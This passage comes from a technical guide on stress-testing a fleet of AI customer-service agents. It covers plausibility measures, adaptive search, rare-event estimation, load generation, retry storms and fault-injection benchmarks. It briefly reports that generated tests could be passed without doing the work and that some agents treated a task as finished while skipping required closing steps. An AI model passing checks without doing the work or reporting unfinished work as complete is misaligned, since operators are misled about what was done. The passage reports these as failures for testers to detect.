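For a single condition, a natural measure of distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several conditions, the measure also has to reflect how they move together. If contacts and escalations usually rise together, a day when both are high is less surprising than it would be if they were independent, and a day when only one is high is more surprising.

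The Mahalanobis distance takes account of both the size of each move and the correlations:

D(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here μ is the list of averages. C is the covariance matrix, a table of each condition's variance (its standard deviation squared) and, for each pair of conditions, their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. With one condition, the formula reduces to the number of standard deviations.

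Earlier researchers set the plausibility limit by probability, for example by searching the region that contains 95% of all outcomes. Breuer and colleagues object that this region grows whenever someone adds a condition, even an irrelevant one. In their example, two managers model the same bond portfolio, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310, and the second calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. An agent tester could similarly enlarge the region by adding 20 tools that the agents never use. A fixed limit on D avoids this problem.

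### The airline's most plausible failing day

Suppose contacts run at m times their normal level, and agents escalate a share e of them, for three hours. The airline fails when 360 cases are waiting. Its staff clear 120 an hour, so this happens if at least 240 new escalations arrive each hour. With 1,000 contacts in a normal hour, failure means:

m × e ≥ 0.24

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. Measured against the normal escalation rate of 2%, the condition becomes:

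ln m + ln(e ÷ 0.02) ≥ ln 12 = 2.485

Both terms are zero on an average day. If each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, with one draw per day, contacts stay between about 0.6 and 1.65 times normal on two days out of three.

If the two terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.707. Failure is 2.485 ÷ 0.707 = 3.51 standard deviations from the mean, which happens on about 1 day in 4,500, or once in 12 years. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the sum is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.949. Failure is then 2.62 standard deviations from the mean and happens on about 1 day in 230.

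Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, give the solution to the reverse problem for normally distributed conditions when the harm is a weighted sum of them, L = cᵀr:

r* = μ + [(ℓ − cᵀμ) ÷ (cᵀCc)] × Cc

The list c holds the weights, which are both 1 for the airline. The formula splits the 2.485 equally, so each term is 1.242. The most plausible failing day therefore has 3.5 times the normal contacts and an escalation rate of 6.9%, whatever the correlation.

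| | No correlation | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the nearest failure | 3.51 | 2.62 |
| Frequency of failing days | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 230 |
| Contacts on the most plausible failing day | 3.5 times normal | 3.5 times normal |
| Escalation rate on that day | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Largest backlog within a distance of 3 | About 140 cases | About 670 cases |

The last row gives the answer to the forward problem. A tester who set k at 3 would pass the airline if the conditions were uncorrelated and fail it if they were correlated.

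The most plausible failing day is the same in both columns because the two terms vary by the same amount and count equally toward failure. Correlation makes them more likely to rise together but doesn't change each term's share of the rise. It would change the shares if the terms varied by different amounts. For example, if the standard deviation of the escalation term were 0.25, the most plausible failing day would have 7.3 times the normal contacts and a 3.3% escalation rate without correlation, and 5.5 times the normal contacts and a 4.4% escalation rate with a correlation of 0.8.

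Correlation makes some other scenarios less plausible. A twelvefold rise in contacts with the escalation rate still at 2% also breaks the airline. This scenario lies 4.97 standard deviations out without correlation but 8.28 with it, because so many contacts would almost certainly come with a higher escalation rate.

The same reasoning reveals a flaw in the airline's first test, which raised contacts to five times normal but left the escalation rate at 2%. Breuer and colleagues show that when a tester fixes some conditions, the most plausible choice for the others is their expected value given the fixed ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected escalation rate at five times the contacts is 7.2%. At that rate, the test would have produced 362 escalations an hour instead of 100, and the airline would have failed instead of passing.

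### Fat tails and lopsided distributions

A normal distribution may make extreme days too rare. Financial data usually have fatter tails, meaning that extreme values are more common. A standard model for such data is Student's t distribution, whose tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. According to Glasserman and colleagues, a t distribution with 5 to 7 degrees of freedom often fits market data well.

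Nobody knows the right number of degrees of freedom for the airline. With 5 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviations, it would fail on about 1 day in 320 without correlation and 1 in 100 with a correlation of 0.8. Fat tails have the largest effect in the uncorrelated case, where they make failures 14 times as frequent. In this model a single random multiplier scales both conditions, so an extreme day for one tends to be an extreme day for the other even if their correlation is zero.

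The most plausible failing day stays the same, but the average failing day becomes more extreme. In the uncorrelated case, the average failing day has about five times the normal contacts and a 10% escalation rate (averaging the logarithms). A tester who averaged the records of past failures would therefore get the original hand-picked scenario again and miss the milder one. For very large losses, Glasserman and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the average by (ν − 1) ÷ ν, where ν is the degrees of freedom. When ν is 5, this gives 3.6 times the normal contacts and a 7.2% escalation rate, which is close to the exact answer.

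*Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) says that work in this field commonly assumes a normal or similarly symmetrical distribution and harm that adds up linearly. The airline example meets the second assumption only because taking logarithms turns its product into a sum.

For lopsided distributions, McNeil measures plausibility by depth instead. With two conditions, a scenario is a point on a chart of possible outcomes, and any straight line through that point divides the outcomes into two sides. The depth is the smallest probability on one side of any such line. It is high near the middle of the distribution, where every line leaves a lot of probability on both sides, and close to zero at the edge, where some line leaves almost none on one side. For a tool that is simply up or down, neither measure works well, and the tester should use the tool's outage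 record directly.

### What a hand-picked scenario missed

Breuer and colleagues compared a hand-picked scenario with one found by search, using a portfolio of 100 loans worth €1 million in total. The customers earned euros but had borrowed Swiss francs. The hand-picked scenario, a 3% fall in GDP, was 5.42 standard deviations from the mean, but it reduced the bank's expected profit on its riskier loans by only €51, from €16,001 to €15,950. Among scenarios at the same distance, the search found one that turned the profit into a loss of €98,101.

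The exchange rate was mainly responsible. When the franc rises sharply, borrowers owe more in euros and more of them default. The GDP scenario was extreme, but in a direction that hardly mattered to this bank.

A mild version of the worst case would also have misled the bank, because the direction of the most harmful move depended on its size. For small moves, the worst scenario was a fall in the franc, which reduced the euro value of the bank's interest margin. When the economists allowed larger moves, the worst scenario was a rise. An agent tester should therefore repeat the search with several limits on how severe the scenarios can be.

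To decide what to fix, Breuer and colleagues calculate how much of the worst loss each condition would cause by itself. In one case the exchange rate alone caused 65% of the loss and the other conditions less than 1%, so about a third arose only because the conditions moved together. The airline is a more extreme case because, on its most plausible failing day, either change alone would produce 69 escalations an hour and no backlog.

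### Adaptive stress testing

The airline's formula leaves out agents that retry, staff who slow down and passengers who call again. Once a simulator includes these, the tester can't write down L(r) and has to run the simulator to find out what happens.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a search method for this situation and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The paper defines failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

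The search program controls the environment rather than the system under test. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and the simulator moves forward. Each complete run gets a score:

score = sum of ln p(xₜ | sₜ) over all steps, plus B if the run fails, or minus d if it does not

The disturbance at step t is xₜ, the simulator's state is sₜ, and p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of that disturbance in that state. B is a fixed bonus, and d measures how far the run was from failing, for example by the smallest distance between the aircraft. If the bonus is large enough, the program first searches for any failure and then for a more likely one.

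Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose disturbances. The program builds a tree of the sequences it has tried, returning often to branches with high scores and occasionally exploring neglected ones. The researchers could not see inside ACAS X, so the program chose random seeds, which are numbers that fix a simulator's random choices. It could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that had led there.

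In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near collisions. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an alert. Few of the 18 had a single cause. In 100 encounters with three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from a coordination system designed for pairs, and none of them moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults. Coordination rules that work for two agents may also fail for three.

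The method took little computing time. In the same time on a laptop, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions. But when a search finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the system is safe or the program looked in the wrong places. The results also depend on the probabilities in the simulator. Some near collisions involved a pilot suddenly steering toward another aircraft, and the researchers judged these even rarer than their model implied, because the model left out the earlier warnings that pilots receive.

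An airline could use the method with 15-minute steps and disturbances such as a rise in contacts or the loss of a tool, but it would have to avoid several problems, including a poor choice of d. If d were the number of cases by which the backlog fell short of 360, every run with fewer than 120 escalations an hour would get the same d, because none of them has a backlog. The search would then have no basis for choosing among these runs, so a better measure is how close escalations come to the staff's capacity.

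Lee and colleagues treat disturbances at different steps as independent given the simulator's state. If that state doesn't record that an outage is under way, a six-hour outage counts as 24 separate unlikely events, and the search will reject it as far too improbable. Replaying a scenario is also difficult because a hosted language model may respond differently to the same input. The tester can record the responses up to the point of return, or run each scenario several times.

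A variant of the method compares two systems by running both on the same seeds and looking for cases where only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and, in a separate search, 39 on which only the older system failed. Before an update, an operator could use this method to look for disruptions that cause the new agents to fail but not the current ones.

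### Estimating how often failure happens

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure, but doesn't estimate the overall probability of failing. Simulating ordinary days and counting the failures would estimate that probability, but for the uncorrelated airline it would take about 450,000 simulated days to reach a standard error of 10%. With real agents, one three-hour run of the most plausible failing day would involve more than 10,000 conversations.

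Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating bad days on purpose and correcting for it afterwards:

estimated probability = (1 ÷ N) × sum of Iᵢ × f(rᵢ) ÷ g(rᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and Iᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. f is the probability density of the scenario under ordinary conditions, and g is its density under the conditions the tester used. Dividing by g gives little weight to scenarios that the tester made artificially common. If the airline's tester centres the simulated days on the most plausible failing day, about half of them fail, and roughly 400 runs give the same precision as the 450,000.

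The estimate can be precise and still miss some causes of failure. If the tester has made only contacts and escalations more extreme, hardly any runs will include a failure that happens when the airline's staff cannot sign in. The estimate will then probably be too low but look reliable. With many conditions or time steps, a few runs can also end up with nearly all the weight in the estimate.

When nobody knows in advance where to centre the runs, the tester can use the cross-entropy method to find out. They simulate ordinary days, keep the worst tenth and centre the next round on the average of those days, weighted as in importance sampling. For the uncorrelated airline, a first round of 1,000 days would move the centre to about 1.9 times the normal contacts and a 3.7% escalation rate. By the third round, about 40% of the simulated days would fail. The method can settle on the first kind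 of failure it reaches, so the tester should start it from several places.

Lee and colleagues point out that importance sampling and the cross-entropy method speed up the search for rare events but do not make use of how a scenario unfolds over time. With splitting, the tester uses that progression by picking stages on the way to failure, such as 90, 180, 270 and 360 waiting cases. Whenever a run reaches a stage, the program saves its state and restarts many copies from there, each with different random events. If one run in eight gets from each stage to the next, the probability of failure is (1/8)⁴, or 1 in 4,096. With 1,000 runs per stage, about 125 reach failure, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would produce about one failure.

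Saving a run is easy in a simple queue model but harder with agents, because the copy must include every conversation, database entry and pending request. Splitting also helps little with sudden failures, such as a data centre losing power, because there is no intermediate stage to copy the run from.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare failures from tests that may contain none. For each test query, they estimate the probability that a language model's response will show an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they can extend the trend from a small test to a large deployment. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests contained.

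This method could help the airline check whether its agents will stay within its limit on irreversible mistakes, since a tester can't try every request they will handle in a year. But the trend holds only if the mix of queries stays the same. Passengers stranded by a storm ask different questions, so the airline would need a separate forecast for those. The method also treats each query separately, so it cannot show whether requests would back up in a queue.

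### Language models that write the tests

All these methods vary conditions that a person has already listed. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent new tests. The model starts with a benchmark task that an agent has failed and builds a variation with its own environment, instructions, reference solution and checker. ProbeAgent then confirms that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model session looks for shortcuts and missing instructions.

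If the agent fails the new test, the model proposes a cause and writes "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. For example, an agent that didn't save a spreadsheet might get a database task that also requires saving a file. Finally, the program groups the failures by cause.

Huang and colleagues built 347 environments from 14 starting tasks and collected 1,244 failures across 22 agent configurations. In one recurring failure, some agents transferred a customer to a human, then treated the job as finished and skipped the closing steps that the task required. At the airline, this might count as a successful escalation even though the passenger's record was incomplete.

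Many of the generated tests were faulty. In 1,451 rounds of building, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass without doing the work. Even after this screening, a manual check of 20 environments found six with a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format. The researchers also tested 119 explanations, of which 48 did not recur in any sibling task and only 20 met their standard for a recurring behaviour. An operator therefore shouldn't redesign its agents based on one plausible explanation of one failure.

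The builder could spend up to 30 minutes on each candidate. In the main set of 16 configurations, the agents under test read about 390,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run on average. That is affordable for single agents but expensive for a fleet. When a full evaluation takes too long, Glasserman and colleagues suggest using a simplified model to find the most likely loss scenarios and evaluating only those in full. For the airline, a queue model with simple rules for the agents could narrow thousands of scenarios to ten.

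ProbeAgent looks for as many distinct failures as its budget allows, regardless of how likely they are, and it tests one agent at a time. A tester could still have a language model write timelines of demand and outages for a fleet of agents. The simulator would then calculate the harm from each timeline, and people would use incident records to judge how plausible it is.

### Who decides what is plausible

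Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 made the airline's failure 20 times as frequent. The correlation is hard to estimate, because a year of records might include only two or three disrupted days, and the correlation on ordinary days may not hold during a storm. Whether the test finds a problem therefore depends largely on the correlation the tester chooses.

The team that wants to launch the agents should not set the plausibility limit alone, for the same reason that bank boards were poor judges of extreme scenarios before the financial crisis. It is better for someone outside the team to set the limit, and a range for each uncertain number, before the search begins. The results should then cover both ends of the range. Reporting "between 1 day in 230 and 1 in 4,500" is less satisfying than giving a single figure, but it is more honest and shows the operator which data to collect.

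A scenario that has already happened to a similar operator should count as plausible, however large its distance. A huge distance would only mean that the assumed distribution was wrong, as it was for Goldman Sachs's losses in 2007.

### Finding more than one failure, and knowing when to stop

An optimizer returns its best answer, often with many near copies. The 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed came from 10 starting encounters. Glasserman and colleagues warn that relying on a single scenario, even the most likely one, can mislead. In their currency example, the most likely loss scenario included a rise in the yen, which by itself would have made the portfolio money. The data were also consistent with a wide range of other moves in the yen.

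One remedy is to remove each failure from the simulator and search again. If the airline's tester gives the help desk unlimited staff, the next search can't return another backlog and may find the wrongly cancelled tickets. Another remedy is to spread the scenarios out from the start. In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko test a sparse grid of scenarios across the plausible range to reduce blind spots. *Stress Testing with Multiple Scenarios* uses a wide range of economic scenarios to find where euro area banks are weakest.

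The tester then has to decide which failures count as the same. When Huang and colleagues linked similar failures in pairs without checking that all the failures in each group were similar, chains of links merged 505 groups into 23. One of the 23 contained 650 of the 961 failures. For a fleet, a practical test is to treat two failures as the same if one fix would prevent both.

The search needs checking as much as the simulator does. The tester can plant some known weaknesses, such as a backup service that fails under heavy load, and count how many the search finds. The number of runs needed to support a claim depends partly on how rare the failure is. Once the search has passed the check with planted weaknesses, it is reasonable to stop when the last quarter of the budget has turned up no new cause within the plausibility limit. It makes sense to stop much earlier if the search finds a failure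 that would happen every month, because fixing it will change the system and the results.

### Workshops with the people who run the system

A supervisor at the airline might know that staff approve refunds in batches on busy nights, or that half of them sign in through the same office network. A search can't use these facts until someone adds them to the simulator.

A structured workshop is one way to collect scenarios that could cause the failure. The organizer starts with the failure, in which 360 passengers are waiting at 7 PM, and asks the group to explain how it happened. The people who answer escalations should attend, along with engineers and someone who deals with suppliers. Each person writes down an explanation before anyone speaks, so that the most senior engineer's theory doesn't sway the others. The group then traces each explanation back to a shared dependency and asks what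 else could disable it. The Climate Centre's *Stress-testing systems*, a guide to compound and cascading risks, also has users define the system before they choose what to stress it with.

The case for workshops rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It describes a program that interviews an agent's designer, reads the agent's code and searches for known problems with similar systems. The program then makes its tests harder when the agent passes and easier when it fails. It tested a travel planner and an agent that writes encyclopedia articles in 20 to 30 minutes, while a round with ten human testers took days. Its results became more erratic when the researchers removed the code analysis and web search, so background knowledge about the system seems to help.

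The program explored each suspected weakness in depth, while the human testers followed their own varied concerns. Komoravolu and Mrini regard the two approaches as complementary. But their testers were professional annotators trying out a single agent, so the study offers little evidence about what operators know about a fleet.

People also have blind spots. They give recent events too much weight, as the banks in the ECB's exercise may have done, and few could work out that 3.5 times the contacts and a 6.9% escalation rate would make the airline fail. Workshops and search programs are therefore most useful when alternated. The tester can show the staff that scenario and ask what such a day would be like. They might say that the storm would keep a third of them from getting to work. Capacity would then drop from 120 cases an hour to 80, and failure would require m × e of only 0.20. If this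 happened on every day that busy, the airline would fail on about 1 day in 130 instead of 1 in 230, assuming a correlation of 0.8.

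## Building the test environment and loading it

The search gives the airline's tester a short description of a bad day, in which contacts run at 3.5 times their normal level for three hours and the agents escalate 6.9% of them. The tester then has to run the agents through that day.

Bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve can calculate what a recession would do to a bank's loans, but they can't put the bank through one. The airline's agents are software, so the tester can run the same agents that serve passengers through the same simulated storm a thousand times, if the budget allows. The tester still has to imitate the passengers, tools and staff, and a careless imitation of any of them can hide a failure.

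### Turning the scenario into a run

The search took the escalation rate as an input, but in a run with real agents, the rate depends on what the agents decide to escalate. The tester therefore injects a likely cause, such as seat data that has stopped updating, and counts the escalations. If the agents escalate 15% of contacts, 1.6 times the normal number of contacts would be enough to make the airline fail.

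Adding the staff shortage from the workshop, the run might look like this:

| Time | Contacts per hour | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 1,000 | Everything works, and staff can clear 120 cases an hour |
| 0:30 | 3,500 | Seat data stops updating, and a third of the staff can't get to work |
| 3:30 | 1,000 | Seat data updates again, but the absent staff are still missing |
| About 11:30 | 1,000 | The backlog is gone |

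About 240 escalations arrive each hour and staff can clear 80, so the backlog reaches 480 by the end of the storm. It then shrinks by 60 an hour and takes eight hours to clear, which is the airline's limit for recovery. A test that stopped at 3:30 would miss more than two-thirds of the event.

The number of agents to run at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the length of a conversation. If a conversation takes six minutes, 3,500 conversations an hour require about 350 agents. All 350 should share one copy of the booking system. When every agent has its own clean copy, as in a typical-day test, ten agents can each sell the last seat to Denver and all pass.

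A language model can play the passengers. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for building agents, gives an example in which a simulated user talks to the agent for up to eight turns. The toolkit can also simulate the agent's tools. The simulated passengers need their own account with the model provider, because if they share the agents' rate limit, they will slow down just when the fleet is busiest and make the test easier.

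The agents, however, must share one limit. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated coding agents against a simulated model provider that accepted 50 requests a minute. All the agents finished their work when there were five of them, but none did when there were ten, so a test with only five would have missed the problem.

The test environment also needs a queue for staff review, served by a fixed number of simulated reviewers. Each reviewer handles one case at a time, for a period drawn from the airline's records. The agent has to wait as long as it would in real use so that the tester can see whether it holds a seat, asks again or guesses in the meantime.

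Speeding up the simulated clock to shorten a run of nearly 12 hours distorts the results. If the clock runs four times too fast, a model that takes ten seconds to answer appears to take 40, and requests time out that would otherwise have succeeded. The storm should therefore run at normal speed. If the agents behave normally once it is over, the tester can calculate the rest of the recovery with the queue formula.

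Finally, a test that compares two versions of the agents should expose both to the same random events. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026) simulates five agents that share providers' rate limits. It ties every random event to a task and an attempt number, so each scheduling strategy faces the same failures and differences in the results come from the strategies.

### Arrivals that do not wait for answers

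A simple way to create load is to start 350 simulated passengers and have each begin a new conversation when the last one ends. Engineers call this a closed load. It has a serious flaw:

conversations started per hour = simulated passengers ÷ hours per conversation

When conversations take six minutes each, the 350 simulated passengers start 3,500 an hour, as intended. If the stale seat data stretches conversations to 30 minutes, they start only 700. The fleet then appears to cope because its own slowness has cut the load by 80%. Real passengers whose flights have just disappeared from the departures board would start conversations without waiting for earlier passengers to finish.

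With an open load, the tester fixes the arrival times of requests in advance and keeps to them however slowly the system answers. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) used such a schedule to overload a language model server. For agents, the tester should schedule the start of each conversation this way but let the messages within it wait for replies, since a user can't answer a question the agent hasn't asked yet.

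### Overload that outlasts its cause

Sometimes a system stays overloaded after the surge that overloaded it has ended. Distributed systems researchers call this a metastable failure. It usually happens because clients that get no answer try again, and their retries keep the system too busy to answer anyone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes these retry storms as a common source of outages in services that respond to requests.

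*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) sets out the prevailing classification, which has four types because the initial shock can either add work or reduce capacity, and so can the effect that sustains the overload. The airline's storm both adds work by bringing more passengers and reduces capacity by keeping staff at home.

Zhang and Wang measured the effect on a single graphics processor running vLLM, a program that serves language models. Requests arrived at 60% of capacity for two minutes, surged for 107 seconds and returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Each client gave up after 120 seconds without a complete answer, and tried again up to three times. They repeated this with three language models and three sizes of surge:

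| Size of surge | Work left over when it ended | Models that recovered without retries | Models that recovered with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times capacity | 54 seconds | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 times capacity | 107 seconds | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2.7 times capacity | 182 seconds | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With retries on, clients received no answers to requests they first made in the 12 minutes after the largest surge, even though new requests were arriving at only 0.6 times capacity. The surge had left the server with 182 seconds of unfinished work, longer than clients waited for an answer, so new requests timed out before the server reached them. Clients therefore sent each request four times, which raised the load to 2.4 times capacity.

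The same arithmetic gives a quick check for any queue. If each request can be attempted four times and each attempt uses capacity, a system that normally runs above 25% of its capacity can get stuck. The help desk, with 60 requests an hour and capacity for 120, is at risk because four attempts at each request would make 240. The airline's staff normally get 20 cases an hour, so four attempts at each would make 80, which a full team can handle. With a third of the team missing, capacity falls to 80, so the backlog would never clear while agents kept sending duplicates and staff worked through each one.

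Zhang and Wang found that cancelling requests that clients had abandoned wasn't enough to restore service after the largest surge. With cancellation and retries both on, clients got answers to only 13–38% of the requests that followed. In detailed traces of one model, a typical retry that reached the front of the queue did so less than half a second before its own deadline. The server started it, dropped it and received another retry.

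Two other remedies did restore service. One was a retry budget, which refuses retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts. It left about half of the requests from the surge unanswered. The other attached each retry to the work already under way for the same request, so retries added nothing to the queue. Every request from the surge got an answer, though a third to a half of the answers were late. The airline could similarly attach a repeated escalation to the case already waiting, so that the passenger keeps their place.

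These experiments used one type of processor, artificial prompts and one retry policy, so the exact tipping points will differ elsewhere. Zhang and Wang note that a client with a ten-minute timeout would need about ten minutes of leftover work before it got stuck in the same way. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details. A similar one occurred in the AWS outage of October 2025, when reconnection attempts expired before they finished.

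A tester should therefore decide in advance what counts as recovery and keep the run going until the system recovers or clearly won't. Zhang and Wang required two consecutive minutes in which clients got at least 98% of answers on time and the queue was nearly empty. The system may meet this standard after abandoning many earlier requests, so the tester should also follow every passenger to the end. The server's own statistics can be misleading. One of vLLM's counters missed between a fifth and two-thirds of the text the server had admitted for processing, because it counts a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears.

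### How retries multiply

Requests often pass through several pieces of software, and each may have its own retry rule. Suppose an agent's tool library calls a gateway, the gateway calls the booking service, and the booking service calls a database. If the library, gateway and booking service each allow three retries, each makes up to four calls for every one it receives. The database can then get 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls from one agent's request for a seat.

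It rarely gets that many, which is why engineers can overlook the problem for years. If each call to the database fails independently with probability p, and the software makes up to n attempts, the average number of calls is:

average calls = (1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

When p is 1, every attempt fails and the number is simply n.

| Share of calls that fail | One layer (up to 4 attempts) | Three layers (up to 64 attempts) |
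|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

Many agent tests make 10% or 20% of calls fail at random. At those rates, three layers of retries look no worse than one. When a database fails completely, three layers produce 16 times as many calls as one, and the calls arrive while engineers are trying to restart the database. A tester can find this increase only by keeping the database completely down long enough for every layer to use up its retries.

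Retries are still useful. When Agyemang and colleagues switched off parts of their scheduling program to compare their importance, automatic retrying mattered most. Without it, the program lost 9 of 11 agents even when it limited the number of simultaneous requests. Their program spaced out its retries, though, and many of the errors it faced were brief. Retries help with faults that pass in a few seconds but do harm when the fault is overload, so a test needs both kinds of fault.

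### What agents add to an overload

An ordinary program retries as often as its settings allow. An agent can also decide to call a tool again, perhaps with a different search term, after the software below it has given up. If it retries three times, it adds a fourth layer of retries, and 64 calls become 256. No configuration file lists this layer, so the tester has to count the calls in the logs.

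Agents may also take more actions when a task is difficult. Rabanser and colleagues found this for Gemini models and many Claude models on the hardest tasks in a benchmark of general assistance, where the cost per task also became less predictable. During a disruption, many tasks become harder at once, so a fleet of agents can reach its provider's token limit even if the number of passengers hasn't changed.

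Delays can grow as they pass between agents. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a single one-second delay to a team of agents that designs, writes and tests software. Delaying one model call made the job 48 seconds longer on average, and delaying one message between agents made it 59 seconds longer. The medians were only about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Some of the increase may be chance, because such teams take different steps on each run even without a delay. In a simple two-agent system, the same delays added little more than a second.

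When a provider fails, a whole fleet may switch to the same backup. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 conversations at once and made the main model provider fail. All 100 moved to a backup with a strict rate limit, which rejected most of them. The rejected conversations retried in sync at fixed intervals, and this locked them out of the backup permanently. Doubling the wait after each failure and adding a random amount to it solved the problem.

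The high load also exposed a bug in the researchers' own software that corrupted shared data when switches happened at the same time. Neither problem could have appeared with only one conversation running.

Pandey and Singh also found that a backup model needs the whole conversation so far. The backup almost never retained what the customer had said earlier unless it received the full history, which raised retention to 99.2% of 750 switches. But sending the full history makes each request longer, so the switch uses up the backup's token limit faster than the same number of new conversations would. The tester should therefore trigger the switch when many conversations are well under way.

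Agents that crash partway through a task are also expensive. In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started 11 coding agents at once on a shared account, and three of them crashed after using about 45,000 tokens each. An operator who restarts such agents during a disruption pays for the lost work twice.

### What existing agent tests cover

Researchers have been injecting faults into agents' tools for some time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran 1,280 episodes in which agents booked meetings and flights, handled support tickets and took orders. Rewording the tasks and adding distractions cut the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. In a separate comparison of faults, the success rate was lowest under rate limits, at 93.75%, compared with 98.75% under timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 episodes, so the difference is only four episodes. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, date from 2024,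 and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and most of the 15 scored close to the maximum for coping with faults. Faults hit 20% of calls, but the test software retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so the agent sees a lasting failure in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The high scores show that current models handle occasional errors well, but the test didn't measure how they handle an outage.

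*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) presents a method for keeping teams of agents working when some of them fail, and it includes the most demanding of these tests. In the hardest condition, the researchers shut agents down, scrambled their instructions and corrupted their output in the same run. On one set of programming tasks, the success rate of a competing method built to resist errors fell from 68% to under 2%. The success rate of teams using MA-Mesh fell only from 75% to 66%, because the system detects failed agents and replaces them.

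Each agent has an independent 20% chance of suffering each of the three kinds of fault, so faults coincide only by chance. With 100 agents, about 20 would shut down in nearly every run. All 100 would almost never shut down together, which is the case an operator most needs to see.

Testing with independent faults also makes recovery methods look more effective than they are. Lee, Kim and Woo explicitly assume that the components that detect and replace failed agents are always available. That is reasonable when agents fail one at a time, but in a shared outage the replacements would probably be down as well.

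Other recent work improves on particular points. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its permanent, temporary and intermittent faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared recovery methods on 100 tasks with identical faults. Choosing a remedy to suit the fault succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 94.5% for retrying. The gap widened to 94.0% against 85.3% when only one recovery attempt was allowed, so the choice of remedy matters more when few attempts are available.

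| Test | How faults arise | Many agents at once? | Limited human staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Separate chance for each tool call | No | No, although agents can escalate |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Separate chance for each call | No | No |
| Lee, Kim and Woo | Separate chance for each agent | One team per task | No |
| Agyemang and colleagues | Random errors plus one shared rate limit | 5 to 50 | No |
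| Pandey and Singh | Planned failure of the main provider | 100 conversations | No |
| Strands Agents | Tester chooses, and several tools can fail together | Not as a shared load | No |

None of the six includes human capacity, even though that is what ran out in San Francisco. Gupta's support agents can escalate a ticket, but nobody has to answer it, so escalating uses up no human capacity.

Making faults share a cause is not technically difficult. The tester draws each outage once, for the shared dependency, and applies it to every agent and tool that the dependency map links to that dependency. With the Strands Agents toolkit, a tester can already make a flight search time out and a booking tool lose its connection in the same test case. The toolkit's documentation recommends testing single failures first, so that the tester can tell which fault is responsible if a combination later breaks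 the agent. It also suggests raising the severity step by step to see whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Both are good advice, but some of the airline's failures will appear only when faults are combined.

### Testing the live system

Engineers can also inject faults into the real service. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes this practice, chaos engineering, as introducing controlled faults into production systems to check that they tolerate realistic failures. It grew out of work at Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program shut down parts of the company's service at random. Engineers who know that any server may shut down during working hours have a good reason to build a service that keeps running without it.

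A careful live experiment begins with a falsifiable hypothesis. The airline might predict that if its main seat-data feed stops for ten minutes, the agents will switch to the second feed and escalate no more than 4% of cases. The experiment has limited exposure, for example 2% of conversations on a quiet Tuesday. A program ends it automatically under set conditions, such as when a single passenger wrongly loses a seat or 20 cases are waiting. Somebody should check beforehand that the stop switch doesn't rely on the component under test.

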